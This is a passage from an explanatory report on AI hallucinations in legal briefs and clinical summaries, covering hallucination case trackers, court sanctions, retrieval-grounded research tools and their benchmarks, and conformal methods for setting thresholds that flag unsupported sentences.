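where $N$ is the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, $p$ is the share that contain a hallucination, $d$ is the chance that somebody notices, and $r$ is the chance that a court discusses the error and Charlotin finds the decision. Only the number of entries is known. If one faulty filing in ten ends up on the list, there have been about 23,000. If one in a hundred does, there have been about 233,000. And without $N$, neither number gives a rate.

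The 91% has the same problem. An invented case is easier to notice than a misdescribed one, so $d$ is almost certainly higher for invented cases, and the list probably exaggerates their share.

Lists also differ in what they include. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. Another tracker still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. People representing themselves account for 64% of its entries, but Lee warns that this doesn't establish how often different groups make errors. The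 Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

If an existence check removes every invented case but fixes no other errors, misdescribed cases will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if their number stays the same.

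Existence checks could also increase the number of misgrounded citations. When a check finds that *Bray* doesn't exist, the drafting tool may search for a real case on the same topic and attach it to the same sentence. If the model invented the rule as well as the case, the new citation is misgrounded, but the brief will pass the existence check. A lawyer who sees a "verified" mark may also be less inclined to open the case.

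A list of detected cases would make such a shift look like progress. Suppose courts notice 30% of filings with invented cases and 5% of filings that only misdescribe real ones:

| | Filings with invented cases | Filings that only misdescribe real cases | All faulty filings | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before existence checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 350 |
| After existence checks | 200 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 135 |

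The list shrinks by 61%, while the number of faulty filings falls by only 15%.

Charlotin's counts fell during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but part of it may reflect a delay in finding cases, because he keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between Vaquill's count and Robert's article. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were from before then.

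Better models are a plausible explanation for the 2026 decline, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The early GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. That rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. These results end before 2026, so they can't explain that year's decline.

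No one appears to have published a count of errors by type and year that would show whether misdescribed cases are replacing invented ones. Individual cases show only that misdescriptions of real cases do reach court filings. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, a tool built on a legal database. His briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. Such errors aren't new, since Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresentations of case law alongside ten fabrications. A better test would be to run all four checks on every citation in a random sample of filings from each year.

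### Sanctions and the duty to verify

Courts have held the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for checking its citations, even when other people or software did the checking. In *Farris*, the lawyer relied on his staff to supervise the tool's output. The appeal court held that he should have examined every citation, and that citing real cases did not excuse him. In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska court stressed that the duty is the same whether or not a lawyer uses AI. It struck two citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

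Penalties vary with each person's role. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. In Massachusetts, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three of his filings contained "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the US entries that involve lawyers and record a payment, counting both fines and awards of legal fees.

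A lawyer's honesty after an error is discovered can matter as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. It instructed lawyers who learn of such an error to tell the court and the other side immediately and disclose its source.

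Several lawyers got into more trouble when they corrected their filings. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from 2025, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them. The court called this a coverup, and the penalties reached $110,204. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who asked Claude to fix false quotations and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven false quotations remained, and the judge fined him $1,000.

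*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how a correction can make an error harder to find. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of real cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but spared the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

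A text search could have caught the error with the quotation marks in place. Without them, the sentences would pass both the existence check and the quotation check, and only a person who read the cases, or a judge model that compared them with the brief, could find the error. A drafting tool that removes a failed quotation should therefore treat the remaining text as a new claim and check whether the case supports it.

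## Grounding drafts in retrieved sources

Retrieval grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), happens before the model writes, whereas the checks described so far run on text it has already written. A program finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's input with the question, so the model can write from a court's actual words instead of from what it learned from its training text.

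### From index to answer

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool whether an email satisfies a written-notice clause. The tool's developer has already built an index by cutting every decision into passages and storing each one with labels such as its court and date. The index also holds an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. The tool turns the lawyer's question into a query with its own embedding and ranks the passages by how close they are to it, often using cosine similarity:

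$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ and $d$ are the embeddings of the query and the passage. A value near 1 means that the query and passage cover much the same subject. The tool puts the top few passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them.

Each step can introduce a different error. These examples come from the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested.

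| Step | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Index | It contains an outdated document | Westlaw's tool repeated a rule from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point |
| Query | It targets the wrong issue | For a question about a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found sources on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, not on negligence |
| Ranking | Similar wording puts the wrong document first | For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term |
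| Reading | The model misreads the right document | Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognizing players' rights in a video game, when the court was only describing the defendant's announcement |
| Writing | The model fills a gap from memory | Ask Practical Law AI gave the old abortion standard and cited an article with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title |

We can only guess at the cause of the last error. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training text when a retrieved passage conflicts with it, and the training text probably contained far more about the old standard than about its end. The tools list the documents they retrieved but don't show which passages the model received, so an outsider can't confirm this explanation.

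Cosine similarity measures subject matter, not legal authority, so an overruled decision can be the closest match to a question. A legal tool therefore also has to filter cases by court, date and later treatment. In the Missouri example, the answer gave the outdated rule without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations after writing the answer and hid any case that its citator had red-flagged. If so, the filter removed the warning sign but left the false statement in the answer. Removing overruled cases before the model reads the passages would avoid this.

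### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered 202 questions on March 22, 2024, before running them, so they couldn't pick questions they already knew the tools would fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed. Another 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Team members with legal expertise scored every answer by hand, counting it as accurate only if it was correct and grounded.

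| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 17% | 62% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out refusals and answers without citations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as likely to be hallucinated as one from Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains why it so often failed to give a complete answer. With 202 questions, the 95% interval around 17% runs from about 12% to 23%.

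The team also put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents, and it hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX. The team prompted GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised that figure. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4 too, so the drop from 43% to 33% is the study's closest test of one model with and without retrieval. Part of the drop came from Westlaw's tool answering fewer questions. Magesh and colleagues found that when the tool did answer, its answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

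They also judged what had contributed to each hallucination. One answer can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinations, so comparing the tools requires multiplying by their hallucination rates. After that adjustment, poor searches contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% and 20% of questions, respectively. Westlaw's tool did worse mainly because it misread what it found, which a better search engine would have done little to fix. For example, it reported the opposite of the Supreme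 Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*.

This study found few cases in which the tools agreed with a user's false premise, and the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. LLRX's review of the research nevertheless cites the study when it describes such agreement as one of the most dangerous patterns.

### Newer products and newer tests

In a June 2026 LLRX article, Charlotin called the study "old and outdated," though he also rejects any claim that today's tools never hallucinate. The study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel released that August, according to another LLRX article.

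The criticism is right about the percentages, and Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during testing. The types of error are likely to last longer than the percentages. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, whose briefs contained false quotations, appears to have used CoCounsel after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

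Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a newer independent test of research products, *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms wrote its 200 questions, which are typical of private practice. In July 2025, Vals AI put them to three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT with web search. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

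The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The four products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. The legal products' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, for which they scored six points higher on average. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information, probably because it could search the open web.

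These figures don't give a hallucination rate, because the graders could give partial credit. A score of 80% could mean that about one answer in five contains an error, as LLRX concludes, or that many answers have small gaps. The questions also specified where to look, for example in federal case law, which made retrieval easier. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

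Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's permission and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex agreed to enter Vincent AI and then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test but did not want its results published. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will be higher than the average for the whole market. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

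Some of the missing companies have let their systems be tested on other tasks. An earlier Vals AI report, on tasks such as extracting and summarizing information, included CoCounsel and Vincent AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Daniel Ho, one of Magesh's co-authors, told Law360's Lerner that companies claiming their systems don't hallucinate have a responsibility to provide evidence. Until they do, a law firm can require a trial on its own questions before buying.

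Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026, with a score of 88.56%. LegalBench mostly tests how well a model analyzes legal text supplied in the prompt, so this score doesn't show whether a research product would find the right text.

### Retrieval design in the cardiology study

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026) varied only the search. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim about a guideline against five retrieved passages. If it marked a claim "refuted", GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim, for up to three rounds. The study used retrieval to check answers rather than to write them, but the search must find relevant passages in both cases.

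The researchers compared four designs, with three runs of each, and audited by hand all 606 claims refuted on the first check.

| Passages searched | Claims refuted | Real hallucinations among them | Distinct hallucinations found, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 large passages | 141 | 63 (44.7%) | 42 |
| 1,035 small passages | 154 | 72 (46.8%) | 42 |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 (45.2%) | 43 |
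| Small passages from the right section | 154 | 78 (50.6%) | 47 |

Cutting recommendation tables into single recommendations let the verifier find more hallucinations but also produced more false alarms. Restricting the search to the right section gave the best results, about six percentage points better than using large passages, though that gain could be chance. It also depended on a hint, because the filter used the sections from which the researchers had written each question. The tool would get a similar hint if a doctor opened it from a page of the guideline, but not if the doctor typed a question into an empty box.

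Of the 606 refuted claims, 235 agreed with the guideline and were plain verifier errors. Another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. An index that labels each passage with its guideline version could help the verifier recognize that last group.

A better judge would probably help more than a better search. Given the same claims and passages, GPT-5.4 also refuted 234 of the 284 real hallucinations but only 113 of the 235 verifier errors. If the system had acted only when both models refuted a claim, about 61% of the claims it refuted would have been real hallucinations, up from 47%, and it would still have caught 82% of the real hallucinations the first model caught.

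The verifier was also inconsistent across runs. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. These figures are too high because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged.

The study reports that genuine errors remained in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure counts only claims that the verifier was still refuting at the end. A doctor's review of 100 claims that the verifier had accepted implied that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 across the 1,920 answers. That is nearly one error for every four answers, with a 95% interval from one in 20 to one in two. Most of these errors would have stayed in the final text, because the system rewrites only claims it refutes. The errors were small but clinical, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170.

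Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier was still refuting at the end. Typically, the verifier had wrongly refuted a correct claim and GPT-5.4 then changed it into a false one.

### Quotations that support the whole claim

When a tool cites a 100-page guideline, the doctor still has to find the relevant sentence. A tool can instead print the guideline's exact words beside each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) tested how well 14 models do this, using 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections and the same instruction to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim.

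A program matched each quotation against the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A judge model then decided whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim. If it covered only part of the claim, the judge searched the sections for the missing evidence. The table shows 7 of the 14 models.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported after the extra search |
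|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models quoted accurately but quoted too little to support their full claims. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose. The starting week may well be in the guideline, though a doctor can't tell from the screen, and a real quotation beside the sentence makes all of it look verified.

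The extra search found full support for most of the remaining claims, and quotations that contradicted a claim were extremely rare for every model, so the 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 does not measure hallucination. The other 14.9% is not a hallucination rate either, because the extra search covered only claims with details missing from the quotation. Longer sentences were harder to support in full, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

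Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and both agreed well with the judge (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). The support for the extra search is weaker, because the same model looked for the missing evidence and decided whether it was enough. The questions were also close to a best case, because the researchers wrote each one from a section of the guidelines, while in daily use the guidelines will not answer some questions.

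Asking for quotations that cover every point of a claim improved most models, though a gap remained. A drafting tool could also run the extra search itself and show the longer quotation. If it finds no such quotation, it could cut the unsupported detail or mark it for the doctor.

For the ranking step, the study also found that a model choosing sections from short summaries identified the right section more often than ranking by embeddings or keywords did, and it returned fewer sections.

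### Refusing when the passages fall short

Before writing, a tool can check whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it can search again or report what is missing. Otherwise the model may invent the missing information. LLRX describes tests in which tools made up a liability cap when asked about one that had been redacted from the contract.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves sources in stages. A model first answers from memory, and the system stops there if it rates the answer's claims as reliable enough. Otherwise, it searches trusted sources on the subject, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks its claims against the evidence. If the claims fail this check, it tries the open web, and if that fails too, it gives no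 answer. Skipping retrieval when the first answer seems reliable is a weak point for clinical or legal use, because models can repeat the same mistake with great confidence. Haque and colleagues found that the system tended to accept false premises, and they suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching.

Refusing to answer some questions reduces hallucinations but also loses good answers. Suppose the search finds enough evidence for 80 of 100 questions. The model hallucinates on 10% of those and on 60% of the other 20, and its remaining answers are good. Suppose also that a sufficiency check refuses 80% of the questions with too little evidence and 10% of those with enough.

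| | Hallucinations | Good answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 20.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Refuse when evidence looks insufficient | 9.6 | 66.4 | 24 |

The check prevents 10.4 hallucinations but loses 13.6 good answers. It is worthwhile if the harm from a hallucination is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good answer, which seems likely for a drug dose or a filing deadline. A lawyer taking a first look at an unfamiliar area of law might prefer more answers. A stricter check would prevent more hallucinations but refuse more questions, and a firm can use labelled examples to choose the cutoff.

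Refusing to answer helps only if the tool refuses questions it would otherwise get wrong, so frequent refusals don't prove that the remaining answers are safe. In the 2024 test, Ask Practical Law AI gave the most incomplete answers of any tool, and its complete answers also had the highest hallucination rate.

The products in Vals AI's test refused much less often. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported finding no suitable documents for eight of the 200 questions, and Alexi did so for two. In these cases ChatGPT often added an answer from memory, which sometimes earned partial credit. Such an answer can help a lawyer if the tool clearly separates it from the retrieved material, but it is safer to leave it out of a draft that someone will sign.

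A drafting tool rarely needs to refuse to draft a whole document. It can write the supported sections of a brief and insert "no authority found for this point" where the search found nothing. The wording matters because a failed search is weak evidence that something doesn't exist. If the retrieved notes don't mention an allergy, the tool should not write "no known allergies" in the summary.

### What retrieval adds to a 2026 model

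No published study appears to compare a leading 2026 model's clinical or legal drafts with and without retrieval, so the benefit has to be inferred from less direct evidence.

Haque and colleagues compared one model with and without retrieval on 650 general-knowledge questions. A judge model rated the retrieval system's answers better in up to 83.7% of cases, with the best result on questions about who held a position at a certain time. But the model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that stores far fewer facts than a leading one. The retrieval system also checked claims and could refuse to answer, unlike the plain model, so the improvement can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

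In a randomized trial that LLRX describes, 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those using Vincent AI, which retrieves sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students using no AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The two tools also differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

In Liu and colleagues' test of citation checking, GPT-5 caught far more errors when it could search and read court opinions. Finding errors is a different task from avoiding them, but both depend on knowing what a case decided.

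A rough estimate based on the cardiology study suggests that about 5% of GPT-5.4's claims from memory were wrong, with a plausible range from 2.5% to 8.4%. This counts both the hallucinations that the study's verifier found and those it probably missed. On similar questions, perfect retrieval could remove at most that 5%, and a model that misreads passages would remove less. At almost eight claims per answer, 5% still means about four errors in every ten answers.

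Retrieval should help most with facts that the model could not have learned. LLRX describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court had ended the doctrine in June 2024, a month after o3's training data stopped. A newer model's training data would include that decision but not one from last week. A model also can only guess at the contents of a patient's record or a client's file unless it is given the documents.

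A hospital or law firm can measure the benefit of retrieving public sources, such as guidelines and case law, by running the same model and prompt on its own questions with and without the retrieved passages. It should count non-answers as well as hallucinations, and include some questions whose answers aren't in its documents.

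## Setting the threshold for flagging or blocking a draft

Even when a tool retrieves the right sources, some unsupported statements reach the draft. A verifier scores each statement, and a hospital or law firm has to choose the score at which the system flags or blocks the draft. It can weigh the burden of checks against the harm from missed errors, or it can set a limit on how often the system may miss an error.

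### Weighing a check against a miss

Suppose a doctor needs 30 seconds to check a sentence against the transcript, and a missed hallucination costs 50 minutes on average. The 50 minutes covers the staff time needed to correct it later, plus an allowance for harm to patients. If the sentence has probability $p$ of being hallucinated, checking it saves $p$ times 50 minutes on average. With $C$ for the cost of a check and $M$ for the cost of a miss, the check is worthwhile when

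$$p > \frac{C}{M} = \frac{0.5}{50} = 1\%.$$

This assumes that a check always finds the error. If the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the errors they look at, the saving shrinks to $p\,r\,M$ and the threshold rises to $C/(rM)$, which is 2% for a reviewer who catches half. A less effective reviewer should check fewer sentences, because each check achieves less, but making the checks more effective is better. If showing the reviewer the matching line of the transcript cut a check to 10 seconds and raised the catch rate to 80%, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%.

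The harm from a miss also varies with the content. If missing an invented blood thinner does ten times as much harm as missing the average hallucination, the doctor should check a blood thinner when the probability that it was invented is as low as 0.1%. The rule can account for this by weighting $M$ by harm.

A verifier is useful because it separates risky sentences from safe ones. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated. Without a verifier, a doctor has to assume that every sentence carries this same risk. The doctor would then check all 29 sentences of a typical note at a 1% threshold, which takes more than 14 minutes, and none of them at a 2% threshold.

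The rule compares a probability with the ratio of the time a check takes to the time saved by catching a hallucination, so it works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a verifier gives many sentences a score of 0.05, but only 0.5% of them are hallucinated. A doctor who reads the score as a 5% chance of hallucination will check them all. Finding one hallucination will then take 200 checks on average, or 100 minutes, and save only 50 minutes.

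Calibration is hardest to confirm at low probabilities, which matter most for setting the threshold. By the rule of three, confirming that fewer than 1% of sentences with a given score contain hallucinations takes about 300 sentences with that score, all free of hallucinations. Many researchers therefore skip the probabilities and set the threshold directly from labelled drafts.

### Conformal risk control

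Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average rate of a stated failure below a target. It works with any score, calibrated or not. A clinic first defines the failure, for example a note with at least one hallucination that the system did not flag. It also chooses a target risk, alpha. Experts then label $n$ notes, which form the calibration set. For each possible threshold, the clinic calculates $R$, the share of those notes that would have been failures. It uses the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

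$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R+\frac{1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha.$$

If $k$ of the $n$ notes are failures, the left side is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 99 notes and a target of 15%, the clinic can accept at most 14 failures, since $(14+1)/100$ is 15%. With a target of 1%, it can accept none.

In this invented example with 99 notes, the verifier gives each sentence a support score from 0 to 1, so low scores are suspicious.

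| Flag sentences scoring at or below | Flags per note | Notes with a missed hallucination | $(k+1)/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 31 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 19 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 14 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6 | 7% |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 0 | 1% |

For a 15% target, the clinic would choose 0.6. For a 1% target, it would have to flag every sentence.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next note, whose errors nobody knows yet. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines the proof. If the clinic had labelled the next note too, it could have chosen the threshold that flags the fewest notes while letting no more than 15 of the 100 fail. If the next note comes from the same mix as the others, it is as likely as any of them to be a failure, so it would fail at most 15% of the time. Because the clinic doesn't know the next note's label, it counts that note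 as a failure. This can only lead to a more cautious threshold, and extra flags never cause a miss, so the 15% limit still holds.

The 15% is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. With 99 notes and finely graded scores, the true failure rate behind a 15% target would mostly lie between about 9% and 23%. A clinic that wants more certainty needs more notes or a lower target. Even if none of the notes fail, a target of 5% requires at least 19 notes and a target of 1% requires at least 99.

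A target can also be too loose to have any effect. If 12% of a clinic's notes contain a hallucination, a system that flags nothing will typically miss hallucinations in about 12 of 99 notes and still meet a 15% target. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) avoids this by setting a minimum for the share of hallucinations the system catches. The calibration set then consists only of hallucinated answers, which take a lot of work to collect. If 1.5% of sentences are hallucinated, experts would have to read about 6,600 sentences to find 99 examples.

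### How CARE did on medical summaries

CARE, the system Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to flag hallucinations. GPT-5-mini rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average is the sentence's support score. GPT-5 labels the calibration set.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a 33-sentence summary of a visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure. At a threshold of 0.70, CARE flagged six of the sentences. GPT-5 had labelled two of these unsupported: an instruction to monitor blood pressure and report changes, and a statement that a nurse would come in to go over the medications. The other four were false alarms, including a correct sentence about a new prescription for carvedilol, a heart drug.

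Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five summarization tasks with a target of 15%. They randomly split each set of documents into 70% for calibration and 30% for testing, and repeated this 100 times with a new threshold each time.

| Summaries of | Summary sentences flagged | Labelled hallucinations caught | Summaries with a missed hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% |
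| Hospital stays, from one note | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% |
| Hospital stays, from all notes | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% |

The average failure rate stayed below 15% on every task. It was far below 15% for X-rays and articles, probably because an average of five ratings can take only 11 values, and the next looser threshold would have exceeded the target. In a representative split, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.50 for X-rays and articles to 0.80 for hospital stays summarized from all notes. The same score from the same judge therefore meant a different risk in each task, so a threshold taken from another task could be badly wrong.

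For the conversations, the published rates imply that about 28% of flagged sentences were hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of unflagged ones. Under the cost rule, with the costs assumed above, a doctor could reasonably check only the flagged sentences, which would take about two minutes per summary. For X-rays, about 1.5% of unflagged sentences were hallucinated, so it would be worth checking those too.

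Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5. In five of the seven combinations of detector and task that Bedi and colleagues tried, this default missed a hallucination in 15.8% to 19.6% of summaries, above the 15% target. In another, a small entailment model met the target on X-ray summaries but flagged 58% of sentences, which calibration reduced to 40%. Researchers often choose the threshold with the best F1 instead, but this also exceeded the target in 22 of 30 tests, which covered hallucinations and omissions, because F1 sets no limit on missed errors.

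Calibration can't make up for a poor verifier. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, CARE met the target only by flagging every sentence. The guarantee still held, but the doctor would have had to check the whole summary.

The workload also depends on the model that writes the draft. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries, CARE flagged 37% to 62% of sentences on the two tasks tested, compared with about 14% for Llama. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more sentences that the judge rated as only partly supported. CARE may therefore flag more than 8% to 24% of the text when a hospital drafts with a recent model.

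### Why omission flags cover so much of the source

CARE handles omissions separately by flagging sentences in the source. The judge scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. CARE flags the sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. The failure measure is the fraction of a document's omissions that CARE does not flag.

Bedi and colleagues calibrate CARE's two thresholds together. When they calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated filter for missing content, the filter removed many correct flags, and CARE missed 19% to 50% of omissions on average. The joint calibration uses a method called Learn Then Test, which goes through 441 pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the pair that flags everything. For each pair, it tests whether the calibration data rule out a true miss rate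 above 15%, and it stops at the first pair that fails. CARE then uses the passing pair with the fewest flags.

The guarantee for omissions is stronger than the one for hallucinations. With 95% confidence in the calibration, the expected fraction of missed omissions is at most 15%. This guarantee requires at least 19 calibration documents, because $0.85^{19}$ is the first power of 0.85 below 5%. With fewer documents, CARE flags the entire source.

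| Summaries of | Source sentences | Flagged as possible omissions | Omissions missed, average per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 52 | 15 (29%) | 5.7% |
| Hospital stays, from one note | 115 | 71 (62%) | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2 (26%) | 2.0% |
| Hospital stays, from all notes | 359 | 236 (66%) | 9.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 (72%) | 7.4% |

A doctor would have to look at 236 sentences for a hospital stay with all its notes. Even at eight seconds each, roughly the pace of the clinicians in CARE's small reader study, the review would take about half an hour.

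Part of the reason is that summaries of long sources are short and leave out a lot. In 16 hospital-stay documents, GPT-5 labelled 15% of source sentences as important omissions, compared with 3% in 15 conversations. The judge is also poor at distinguishing these sentences from ones the summary can safely skip. At the rates above, only about one in five flags would be a real omission for hospital stays summarized from one note. Copied text also adds redundant flags, since about 19% of the flags for stays with all their notes repeat something CARE had already flagged.

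The statistical guarantee accounts for few of the flags. For hospital stays summarized from one note, a version that picked the best pair of thresholds without a formal guarantee flagged 66 sentences instead of 71. For long records, a better judge of importance would help much more than a less cautious calibration method.

Even with this many flags, CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of documents in the three tasks with long sources. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the fraction of omissions missed, not the number of documents affected.

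### What the guarantee leaves out

A 15% target applies to the average across all documents. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have long, complicated stays, and the system misses a hallucination in 60% of their summaries but in only 10% of everyone else's. The average is 15%, but the patients with the most complicated records get little protection. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on the shorter hospital stays with all their notes and tested on the longer ones, the failure rate rose to 17.5%.

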